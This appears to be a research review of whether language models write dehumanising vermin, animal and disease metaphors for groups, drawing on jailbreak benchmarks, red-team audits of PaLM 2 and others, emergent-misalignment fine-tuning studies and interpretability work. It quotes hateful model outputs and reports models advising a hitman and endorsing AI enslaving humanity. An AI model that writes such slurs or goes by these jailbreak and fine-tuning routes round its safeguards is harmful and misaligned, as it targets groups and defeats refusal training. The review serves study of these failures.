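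OpenAI's two older models improved, with their combined count falling from 1,400 to 455. Becker and colleagues found that only one of the two jailbreaks still worked on GPT-3.5 and neither worked on GPT-4-turbo. The count for Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT rose 49%, from 2,241 to 3,346. These four models can't have changed, because their weights are downloadable and the replication used the same versions, requests and main settings as the original study. The increase must come from the labelling, small technical differences or chance.

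Part of the increase is due to the judge's errors. Becker and colleagues checked its labels by hand on 100 outputs from each model. Their accuracy figures imply that people labelled about 234 of the 900 texts hateful and the judge labelled about 274, so the judge overstated the hate rate by roughly a sixth.

The judge's errors varied widely between models. It disagreed with the human label on 36 of the 100 texts from OPT, 22 from Dolly2 and 1 from GPT-3.5, and on none from GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS. Most of the errors on OPT were harmless texts that the judge called hateful. If 25 of the 36 were errors of this kind, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 460 of OPT's 1,836 outputs, which is more than the whole rise from 310 to 742.

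People also find OPT's text hard to label. In the original study, the human labellers' agreement score was 0.61 for OPT and 0.96 for GPT-4, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An assistant usually either refuses or gives a clear answer, while a base model may move from praise to abuse to something unrelated. The labellers recorded 703 refusals for OPT, but a base model hasn't learned to refuse, so they may have counted some irrelevant text as refusals. An uncorrected comparison between a base model and a jailbroken assistant would therefore tend to exaggerate the base model's hate rate.

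The judge, GPT-5-mini, was also less reliable for some groups than for others. On the hand-labelled texts from the original study, its F1 score for hate was 0.96 for texts about Christians, 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) isolates the effect of the group by changing only its name in a hateful sentence. The change reversed the label for 10.5% of sentence templates with the model Hy4 as judge, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. These differences are especially important for ape comparisons, which usually target Black people, one of the groups for which GPT-5-mini was least reliable.

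### Zero in 1,836 outputs

GPT-4-turbo, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no text that the judge called hateful. That doesn't prove that their true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With n = 1,836, the limit is about 0.16%, or one output in 600. The same limit applies to the metaphor rate if the judge would have recognised the metaphor as hateful. Published studies support few other numerical limits on the metaphor rate.

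The limit applies to this mixture of prompts, a third of which contained no jailbreak. It rises to 0.25% for the 1,224 jailbroken outputs alone, and to 0.49% for the 612 of those that answered negative requests. The researchers also ran every prompt three times, and a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. In the worst case, three runs provide no more information than one, which would triple each limit.

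The figure also depends on the judge. People checked only 100 outputs from each model and found no hateful text in those from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. By the rule of three, that check alone can't rule out a rate of 3%. The judge detected about 92% of the hateful texts in the combined sample, which suggests that the true rate is much lower, but all of those texts came from other models.

The experiment's largest gap is that it tested only two jailbreaks, both public since at least 2025. Developers can train a model to recognise known attacks, and the refusals are consistent with that. Each model received 306 friendly requests in plain form. GPT-5-nano gave 315 answers in total and GPT-OSS gave 316, so they seem to have answered the plain friendly requests and refused almost everything else, including friendly requests that came with a jailbreak. If we treat the two jailbreaks as a random sample,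 their failure on GPT-5-nano means that up to 78% of all jailbreaks could still work on it (1 − √0.05, the upper limit at 95% confidence). More outputs from the same two jailbreaks wouldn't lower that limit.

Mistral-7B-Instruct shows that a newer model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. It refused only six times, and the judge labelled 68% of its outputs hateful, the highest share of the nine models. The newest model in the experiment dates from August 2025, so the results can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would respond.

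### Pests, plagues and cancers

The closest evidence on the metaphors themselves comes from *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, an audit by Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024, first posted in 2023). They collected 1,344,391 responses from ten models, starting with 1,266 religions, nationalities and ethnic groups. In each run, they pushed a model to write increasingly hostile text over several steps. The opening sentence was mild and mentioned no animal, disease or violence, so the metaphors came from the models.

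Most of the analysis covers Google's PaLM 2, run with its adjustable safety filters on the most permissive setting. The model wrote at least one toxic text in 70,477 of 75,960 runs (93%). The filters blocked the first request in 24% of runs about religions, 11% of runs about nationalities and 5% of runs about ethnic groups. Google has strengthened its safeguards since the researchers told it about the results.

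Dutta and colleagues print one antisemitic or racist example from each of the nine other models. Three contain an explicit animal, vermin or disease metaphor, all about Jews. Tulu called them pests and a cancer, Vicuna called them a plague, and Guanaco called them a cancer. Mistral's example comes close, because it describes Black people as subhuman creatures and recommends treating them like animals. The other five contain other kinds of hate, such as Holocaust denial and claims of genetic inferiority. One of these, from MPT, calls Jews the devil's spawn, which is dehumanising but outside the definition.

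PaLM 2 used parasite and plague metaphors for Jews and wrote that Black people are apes. Google's safety ratings gave the ape sentence a "low" probability of being derogatory. In runs that started with American political parties, the model called Democrats vermin and Republicans a cancer, so it also used these metaphors for groups that don't have a long history of being described this way.

All three clear examples from other models also call for the group to be eradicated or exterminated. In PaLM 2's output, "exterminated" was one of the words that most often followed "should", "must" and similar terms. This fits Over's view that calling people vermin suggests what to do with them. But the researchers chose the examples and had asked for increasingly extreme text, so the metaphor and the threat may appear together more often here than in other hateful writing.

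The team trained word vectors on PaLM 2's output with the program FastText to look for wider patterns. "Parasitic" was the tenth-closest word to "jews", after words such as "greedy", "conniving" and "scheming". The ten closest words to "christians", "muslims", "atheists", "hindus" and "sikhs" included no animal, parasite or disease terms. The closest words to "vermins" included "infesting", "subhuman", "swarming", "pestilence" and "parasites".

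These lists show that PaLM 2 used many vermin-related words and that some of them were close to its words for Jews. They don't show how often it called anyone vermin. The output contained more than 350,000 texts, and FastText computed a vector for every word that appeared at least ten times, so a word on these lists could be extremely rare. FastText also builds its vectors partly from fragments of two to four letters, so "vermin" and "verminous" would be near "vermins" whatever the texts were about. Spelling can't explain why "pestilence" and "swarming" are near it too. But none of the words closest to "vermins" names a group, so that list can't show whom the model was describing.

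The audit has some evidence on use and mention. The researchers read 300 of PaLM 2's texts that contained words such as "exterminated" or "gassed". About 80% had no disclaimer, 15% included a warning or criticism, and 4% attributed the hateful views to another group. Attributing a view to someone else turns use into mention, at least in form, but a warning at the end of a hateful passage doesn't. Some of Tulu's texts fit neither category well. It sometimes gave advice on making a text more hateful instead of writing abuse itself, and one suggestion was to equate Jews with animals, vermin or disease.

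Dutta and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They report that both models resisted it, but give no counts. In the original HateBench study, however, 59% of GPT-3.5's outputs were hateful, even though a third of the prompts contained no jailbreak. A model that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another, so the zeros for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS don't show that those models would resist other attacks.

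### Targets and words that nobody requested

The audit allowed the models to add new groups to their attacks but didn't suggest any. PaLM 2 repeatedly added the same few: Jews, women, Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people, Asians, immigrants, Chinese people, feminists and liberals. Several of these, including women and immigrants, were not among the 1,266 starting groups. When the researchers removed the permission to add groups, PaLM 2 still added some, but fewer. It had learned which groups people commonly attack, and it added them even in runs that began with an obscure ethnic minority.

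*Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) followed up one set of unrequested targets, people with mental-health conditions. The researchers analysed 190,599 outputs from Mistral 7B, and a second model labelled only 240 of them non-toxic. None of the runs started with a mental-health group, but the model produced attacks on 195 such groups, under names such as "people with bipolar disorder". The researchers linked two groups whenever one followed the other in successive texts. Mental-health groups made up 0.8% of the names and about 2% of the links.

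They interpret this as a tendency to single out these groups, but the pattern could partly come from lists. If the model attacks a dozen disorders in one text and repeats them in the next, each name gains many links at once. The largest cluster, which includes dyslexia, dyscalculia and panic disorder, looks like the result of such lists.

Magu and colleagues also report that the language became more stigmatising once the texts mentioned mental-health groups. The share of targets portrayed as deserving lower status or discrimination was 70 percentage points higher in the first text that mentioned such a group than in the first text of the run. But every run was designed to become more hostile, so later texts would probably have scored higher whichever group they attacked. The study measures stigma, and many of its printed examples call people a burden or demand their removal without comparing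 them to anything.

In the audit, only PaLM 2 used *Untermenschen*, the Nazi word for "subhumans", in its hostile texts. When the researchers asked other models to use the word in a sentence, Mistral, Tulu and Alpaca all did so correctly, mentioning it in sentences about Nazi propaganda rather than applying it to anyone. These three models therefore knew the word, even though they did not use it in their hostile texts.

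Dutta and colleagues wonder whether PaLM 2 used the word *Untermenschen* because it was trained on more Nazi-sympathising text or because it was a much larger model. A simpler possible explanation is that they ran PaLM 2 with 30 combinations of settings and most of the other models with six, which gave it about five times as many chances to produce a rare word. *Untermenschen* describes people as less than human but doesn't name an animal or a disease, so it would not count towards a metaphor rate.

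The researchers have released the full set of responses, so anyone with access could estimate a metaphor rate by reading a random sample. A sample of 1,000 texts would give a margin of error of at most about three percentage points. The sample should include no more than one text per run, because a model that introduces a metaphor at one step often repeats it at the next. The result would apply only to text from models that someone had deliberately pushed towards hostility, but it would be the first published metaphor rate of its kind.

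### The ADL's tests of open-weight models

*The Safety Divide*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), covers 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The ADL, an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, uses the results to argue for stricter oversight of such models. Its researchers wrote ten prompts of the kind a determined user without technical skills might try and ran each one ten times on every model, for 1,700 responses.

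The ADL found harmful content in 68% of responses to a request about untraceable guns and silencers, and in 44% of responses to a request for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. These are among its most prominent results, but they don't measure how models describe groups. A request for Holocaust-denial material is more relevant, and 14% of responses to it, or about 24 of 170, contained harmful content. The ADL also reports that no open model refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a model can answer such a prompt by explaining why the theory is false.

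The ADL combined three rates into an overall "guardrail score":

score = W_R · R + W_E · (1 − E) + (1 − W_R − W_E) · (1 − H)

R is the share of responses that refuse, E is the share that use an evasive phrase such as "for educational purposes only", and H is the share with harmful content. The weights W_R and W_E vary by prompt. Among the models compared, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored best, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 scored worst, with 57. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, even if the questions are harmless. The ADL left GPT-OSS out of most of the results because it came close to this, with a score of 99.

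All three rates come from searches for keywords and phrases, with some human review. The ADL's examples of hate-speech keywords are "racist", "sexist" and "discriminate", which are at least as likely to appear in a condemnation of hatred as in an expression of it. This may help explain why, of the two closed models the ADL tested for comparison, GPT-5 had a harmful-content rate of 26% and the older GPT-4o had 0%. The ADL notes that GPT-5 refuses less often and tends to discuss prejudiced claims within its answers, so a keyword search could flag its criticism of them. The searches could also miss hateful text, since none of these example keywords would flag a response that called Jews vermin.

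## What narrowly fine-tuned models write

Models fine-tuned on hateful text predictably write hateful text. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned the open base model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from "Politically Incorrect", a board on the forum 4chan known for racist and antisemitic abuse. He named the model GPT-4chan and let it post on the board, where it wrote much as the human users did. There is no known count of its animal or disease metaphors, and a high count would mainly reflect the language of the board. GPT-J also had no refusal training, so GPT-4chan can't show how fine-tuning affects a model that has some.

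Emergent misalignment is more puzzling, because a model can become hostile to social groups after fine-tuning on data that contain nothing about them. Researchers have mostly measured it with general scores for harmful answers. It is not known how often these models use animal, vermin or disease metaphors.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the main account of the effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which followed a preprint from February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers contained only code, with no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, as intended.

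The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly and what it thought about gender roles. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1 and discarded incoherent ones. GPT-4o rated each answer for harm from 0 to 100. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. One answer advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Others praised Nazi ideology or recommended that AI enslave humanity.

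Fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model malicious, so training on code is not enough. Nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, since an assistant that adds a security flaw to a user's program without warning is acting badly, unlike one that supplies a requested example.

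The researchers also jailbroke a model by fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. It complied but didn't become broadly malicious. Unlike this jailbroken model, the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. An insecure-code model might refuse to write an insult on request and then produce one in reply to a harmless question, so a test made up of hateful requests could miss the problem.

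The judge counted harm of any kind, and only the question about gender roles concerns a social group, so the figures of 20% and 50% don't measure how often the models wrote hateful answers or used these metaphors. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, which is hateful but doesn't necessarily involve comparing anyone to an animal.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning data contained no words about people. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, and it produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of these sequences. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the number tasks. Asking for answers as Python or JSON likewise raised the misalignment rate of the model fine-tuned on insecure code.

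The effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment with a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After fine-tuning, the model answered everything with code, so they placed their questions inside the code of a small web application. In this setting, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did. The researchers advise caution about the exact rates because some answers were both insecure code and misaligned, such as a script that displayed an invitation to join a cult.

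### AE Studio's questions about groups

AE Studio, a company that sells AI alignment services, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it would prefer for various ethnic and religious groups. The original GPT-4o gave only positive answers. The company's research director, Cameron Berg, and chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, described the results in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article in June 2025, reprinted in MindBlog's *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025).

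| Group in the question | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Arabs | 10% hostile |
| Muslims | 7% hostile |
| Black people, Hispanics, Christians, Buddhists | Under 5% hostile for each |
| Jews | Nearly five times as often as Black people |
| White people | Most "concerning" outputs overall, no rate given |

Berg and Rosenblatt give no percentage for Jews, but rough limits can be worked out from their other figures. If the rate for Black people was below 5%, the rate for Jews was below 25%. It was presumably also above the 10% for Arabs, because Jews were reportedly the subject of extreme hostility more often than any other group. These limits assume that all the figures use the same measure, which is uncertain because Berg and Rosenblatt compare "extremely hostile content" about Jews with how often the model "spoke negatively" about Black people.

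The rate of hostile answers to questions about a group does not always measure hostility towards that group. Some answers to questions about white people called for their eradication, but others were white-supremacist fantasies, which are hostile to everyone else.

The article doesn't explain what made an answer hostile, or whether people or a language model did the labelling. It contains no count of animal or disease metaphors, and none of the answers it quotes about Jews or white people uses one. One answer expresses a wish for a world in which Jews "have been eradicated". People often use that verb for pests and diseases, but the verb alone doesn't compare Jews to either. Dutta and colleagues' jailbroken models, by contrast, sometimes combined calls for eradication with an explicit metaphor. AE Studio's model could have used animal or disease metaphors far less often than it gave hostile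 answers.

*The monster behind the LLM* (2025), a blog post about AE Studio's website for the project, describes the work as open source and well documented. If all the answers are available, counting the metaphors would be a small job, since a thousand questions with a 10% rate of hostile answers would leave about a hundred to read.

Betley and colleagues provide good support for the basic finding that fine-tuning on insecure code can make GPT-4o malicious. The ranking of groups comes from an opinion article by a company with a commercial interest in the subject. With a thousand questions per group, a rate of 10% would have a sampling error of about plus or minus two percentage points. The gap between Jews and Black people would then be much too large to be chance, while the gap between Arabs and Muslims would be less certain. But the article describes only one modified model, and a second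 training run might produce a different ranking. Changing only the random seed altered some of Yahia and colleagues' stereotype scores.

### Separate scores for discrimination and abuse

A more systematic test, though with no count of metaphors, comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Two of the eight are relevant here: discrimination, and abusive or toxic content. For each behaviour they measured how much of the possible increase had occurred:

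Δ = (r_tuned − r_original) / (1 − r_original)

Here r_original is the rate before fine-tuning and r_tuned is the rate after. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every answer shows the behaviour after fine-tuning. If 10% of a model's answers were discriminatory before fine-tuning, a shift of 0.18 would raise that to about 26%.

| Model | Discrimination | Abusive or toxic content |
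|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.698 | 0.644 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.333 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.245 | 0.178 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.224 | 0.162 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.170 | 0.191 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.001 | 0.000 |

The figures are averages over the thirteen datasets. The abuse score is closer to a hate rate, and it also includes refusals in the total, as a hate rate does. The discrimination score leaves out refusals and compares each answer with a reference answer, so a model can do badly on it without writing anything openly hateful. A model can also do badly because it lacks general ability. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly seven percentage points on general ability tests, which may account for part of its high scores.

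Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. A study that used only those questions would have found no effect. The 20% rate for GPT-4o also doesn't carry over to these open models, at least with the fairly gentle training that Domingues and colleagues used.

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on either score, but it is too early to call them immune. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable components to parts of a network instead of retraining every weight. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, these components reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect on it. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

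### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) propose in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per subject. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned, as insecure code does, but correct answers to the same questions did not. In an example from OpenAI's summary, a user asks for ways to make money quickly, and the model trained on bad car advice lists robbing a bank first.

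To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only some kinds of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's activity as it writes:

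h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activity at one layer of the network, d is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other features that affected misalignment were related to sarcasm.

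Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can also change its answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the model learned during pretraining to write as the many different characters in its training text, some of whom would give malicious advice. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens such a character because that makes the bad advice easier to predict, and the character's other habits then appear in answers on every subject.

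If this is right, a fine-tuned model would use vermin metaphors as much as the characters it imitates do. There is little evidence yet that these characters use them. The words listed as most closely linked to the toxic persona feature include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", and none names an animal or a disease. Wang and colleagues' 44 test questions include no category about ethnic or religious groups, although about three questions ask for opinions on humans in general.

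Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering tests on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without harmful fine-tuning, gave a rate of 62%. About a fifth of the features they picked as likely candidates caused misalignment, while features picked at random almost never did, so the result isn't a side effect of disturbing the network.

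The features that worked in these models mostly concerned power and control. One in Gemma 2 produced grandiose declarations about everyone worshipping the speaker, and another produced strict rules about how men and women should behave. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated such features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

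*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether changes to pretraining could prevent models from becoming misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. It compared four models with different pretraining data, including one that had seen extra material about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. This fits the persona explanation if the relevant characters come from fiction and ordinary human conversation, not just from writing about AI.

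### Was the hostility there all along?

Berg and Rosenblatt draw a stronger conclusion from their results. On their website, as quoted in *The monster behind the LLM*, they claim that safety training "merely teaches" a model "to wear a mask". On this view, GPT-4o was already hostile underneath, and fine-tuning it on insecure code only exposed that.

A model that never had the safety training should then be hostile from the start. OpenAI could check this with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which was trained on data without refusals and rewarded for answering every request. Before any narrow fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment. It gave a few kinds of bad answers, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but wasn't malicious in general. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the safety-trained version.

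So the bad advice, rather than the absence of refusal training, made the model broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues' model that complied with harmful requests supports the same conclusion. The mask metaphor describes these results poorly, although a weaker version of the idea is still consistent with them, since the hostile material must come from earlier training. The helpful-only model was still trained to be a useful assistant, so it can't show what GPT-4o was like before any such training. Nobody appears to have asked it AE Studio's questions.

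The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead brought the score down to 0.5%. Because so little ordinary code reversed the change, it seems unlikely that the insecure code had revealed the model's true character.

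### Closeness to the training data

A rival explanation does without personas. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the harm spreads from the training data to questions that the model represents in a similar way. They took the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, and recorded its internal activity on the fine-tuning prompts and on 822 questions from real users. They then measured how far each question was from the average fine-tuning prompt:

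distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here h(x) is the model's activity on question x, and μ is the average activity for the fine-tuning prompts. A language model judge scored the fine-tuned models' answers for "evilness". Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

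The figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the variation between individual questions. They also report the result from the best-performing layer of the network, although many other layers gave similar results. Distance did not predict the effect of adding random fragments of text to the end of a question, which sometimes changed the answer greatly.

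Other results in the study count against treating emergent misalignment as one general evil character. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the internal direction associated with its own misalignment lowered the rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets had simply activated the same character, removing the second direction should also have lowered the rate.

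Li and colleagues also told the original models, without fine-tuning, to be evil. These models gave harmful answers whatever the distance, with an average correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same questions. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't produce an evil persona. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because an instruction to be evil applies equally to every question, whereas a persona strengthened by fine-tuning might appear more readily on questions that resemble the training data. The instructed models' correlations also varied widely around their average, from −0.66 to +0.69.

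The two explanations may therefore be partly compatible, with distance predicting where harmful answers appear and persona features helping to determine what they are like. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning can change every layer, the rate at which a model shows a persona in its training domain often predicts the rate elsewhere.

Neither explanation yet accounts for the ranking of groups in AE Studio's results. Questions about the future of Jews and of Black people differ by a word or two, and there is no obvious reason for one to be closer to insecure code. These distances could be measured in an open model. If they are about equal, the likelier source of the ranking is the pretraining data, in which hostile characters attack some groups more than others. PaLM 2's habit of adding Jews to attacks on unrelated groups, which Dutta and colleagues observed,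 would then have a similar source.

### Harmless but odd data

Harmless fine-tuning data can cause some misalignment. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated two earlier experiments of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. One dataset expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for badly played recorder music, and the other consisted of answers about excrement. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after fine-tuning on the first dataset and 4.52% after fine-tuning on the second.

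These rates are well below the 23% to 27% that Vetter and colleagues found for the same model after fine-tuning on harmful advice, although the two studies scored answers differently. They are still a problem for the idea that the model must infer malicious intent from its training data, because liking a bad recorder solo is not malicious. Perhaps the model associates odd tastes with provocative or antisocial characters, or perhaps any unusual data weaken its earlier training a little. Gupta and colleagues favour treating such rates as a baseline, so that a study of harmful data would have to show a larger effect than odd data alone produce.

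They also scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline cases, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. AE Studio's gap between Muslims and Arabs is smaller than that 9.2-point spread, though the figures for both groups presumably came from one scoring method.

The harmless fine-tuning data most informative about dehumanising metaphors would be data that suggests a particular historical person. Domingues and colleagues mention "persona-implying facts" among the causes of emergent misalignment. In the 2025 experiment they cite, a model began to answer as Adolf Hitler after Betley and co-workers fine-tuned it on biographical details, such as a liking for Wagner, that were each harmless but together fitted him.

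Hitler called Jews parasites in his own writing, so a model that imitated him well would probably do the same, even though the fine-tuning data contained no such sentence. The rate at which this model used such metaphors for Jews or any other group is unknown. It would be straightforward to ask it AE Studio's questions and count the metaphors, but the result would need careful labelling because a model answering as Hitler is like an actor playing a part.

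## What remains under refusal training

The conclusion that safety training only hid an idea that was already in the model combines several claims. When an assistant under pressure calls a group of people vermin, that output may support one of these claims without being evidence for the others.

### Knowledge, ability, tendency and endorsement

A model knows a metaphor if it can use information about it correctly, for example by explaining what *inyenzi* meant in 1994 or by spotting a veiled version in a post. It is able to write the metaphor if some prompt or some change to its weights can lead it to assert the metaphor without supplying the metaphor itself. It tends to write the metaphor if it does so at an appreciable rate in some kind of use. The metaphor rate measures this tendency for a given set of prompts. The model endorses the metaphor if it holds the belief or contempt that the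 sentence expresses.

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It knows the metaphor | Correct explanations, translations and labels |
| It is able to write it | One assertion, if neither the prompt nor new training data supplied the metaphor |
| It tends to write it | A metaphor rate for the kind of use in question |
| It endorses it | No agreed test |

Language models can learn a term without using it, much as a historian of Nazi propaganda who knows dozens of these metaphors could write a convincing pamphlet but never would. In Dutta and colleagues' audit, for example, Mistral, Tulu and Alpaca had learned the word *Untermenschen* but never used it in their hostile texts.

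A model's tendency to use these metaphors depends on the circumstances. A jailbroken model might call a group vermin in 5% of its answers, even if its rate in ordinary conversation is one in a million. Endorsement is the hardest of the four to establish. Smith and his critics disagree about what these words reveal even in people, whose attitudes are fairly stable. A language model may condemn a metaphor in one conversation and assert it in the next because the second prompt required a different character.

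### Was the metaphor there all along?

The argument from pressure has four steps:

1. Under a jailbreak or after narrow fine-tuning, the model asserted that a group of people are vermin.
2. Neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning data contained the metaphor.
3. The model's earlier training must therefore have given it the means to write the sentence.
4. Refusal training came before the pressure and did not remove those means.

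If the second step is true, the argument gives good support for a claim about ability and some for a claim about knowledge. It doesn't show that the model tended to write the metaphor before the pressure, or that it endorsed anything.

The main objection is that the second step is often false. If a user asks for a speech comparing the islanders to rats, the model only returns the user's metaphor. A model fine-tuned on posts from 4chan may have learned the metaphor from those posts. The problem also affects automatic scoring. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rejects a common measure for one of its tests. The prompts in that test contained a great deal of harmful text, and the measure checks only whether an output contains harmful content, so it can't distinguish a new answer from text that a damaged model has copied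 from the prompt.

The best way to answer the objection is to study choices that the prompt leaves open. If a prompt asks for hostile text but names no group, animal or disease, the model has to choose both a target and a metaphor for it. A researcher can then use Le Jeune and colleagues' lift measure to compare how often a given target and metaphor occur together with how often they would by chance.

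Suppose 20% of a model's metaphors are about Jews and 10% of all its metaphors use parasites. If the two were independent, about 2% of its metaphors would call Jews parasites. If 5% did, the lift would be 2.5, meaning 2.5 times the expected share. The prompt couldn't explain the excess, so it would probably come from the model's training text. The 20% would also need explaining, since the prompt didn't mention Jews.

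No one appears to have calculated this figure, but PaLM 2's output contains both kinds of evidence. Its unprompted metaphors included historical pairings, such as Jews with parasites and Black people with apes, and it added targets that nobody had requested. The researchers had asked only for hostility, so the pairings are good evidence that PaLM 2 had learned these particular metaphors. This evidence comes from a single audit of a model that is now several years old.

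A model can also compose a metaphor it has never seen. No propagandist has ever called the imaginary islanders rats, but a model could do so by combining the knowledge that people dislike rats with the knowledge that insults often compare people to things they dislike. The third step of the argument therefore shows only that the model had the knowledge needed to form the metaphor. Pairing a group with an animal historically used to insult it is better evidence of a learned metaphor than an arbitrary pairing, because composition alone would not favour parasites for one group and apes for another.

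### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Some of the most direct evidence that safety training can leave an ability in place comes from a small, old model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a version of GPT-2. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 pairs of vectors. In each pair, a key vector determines when the pair becomes active, and a value vector makes certain words more likely. The layer adds up the value vectors, giving more weight to the more active pairs:

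output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the model's internal activity at that point in the text, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value vectors of pair i, and σ is a function that is close to zero when x and kᵢ don't match.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's internal activity, then looked for the value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's. Most of the vectors they list promote swear words or general insults. One promotes "losers", "filthy", "feces" and "apes", along with several word fragments. A base model's weights therefore already grouped "apes", a word used in racist propaganda, with words for filth and contempt. The vector's top words don't name a social group, so this is evidence about vocabulary, not about a metaphor for people.

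Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that here raises the probability of the harmless continuation and lowers that of the toxic one. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, but small adjustments across many layers shifted the model's activity away from the keys that triggered them.

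When the researchers made seven of the keys easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458. They used no new training text, so the objection about supplied content mostly doesn't apply. The same change would probably raise the toxicity of any version of GPT-2, including the original without safety training, so the close match with the original score is less significant than it looks. But the experiment does show that the preference training left the toxic vectors functional.

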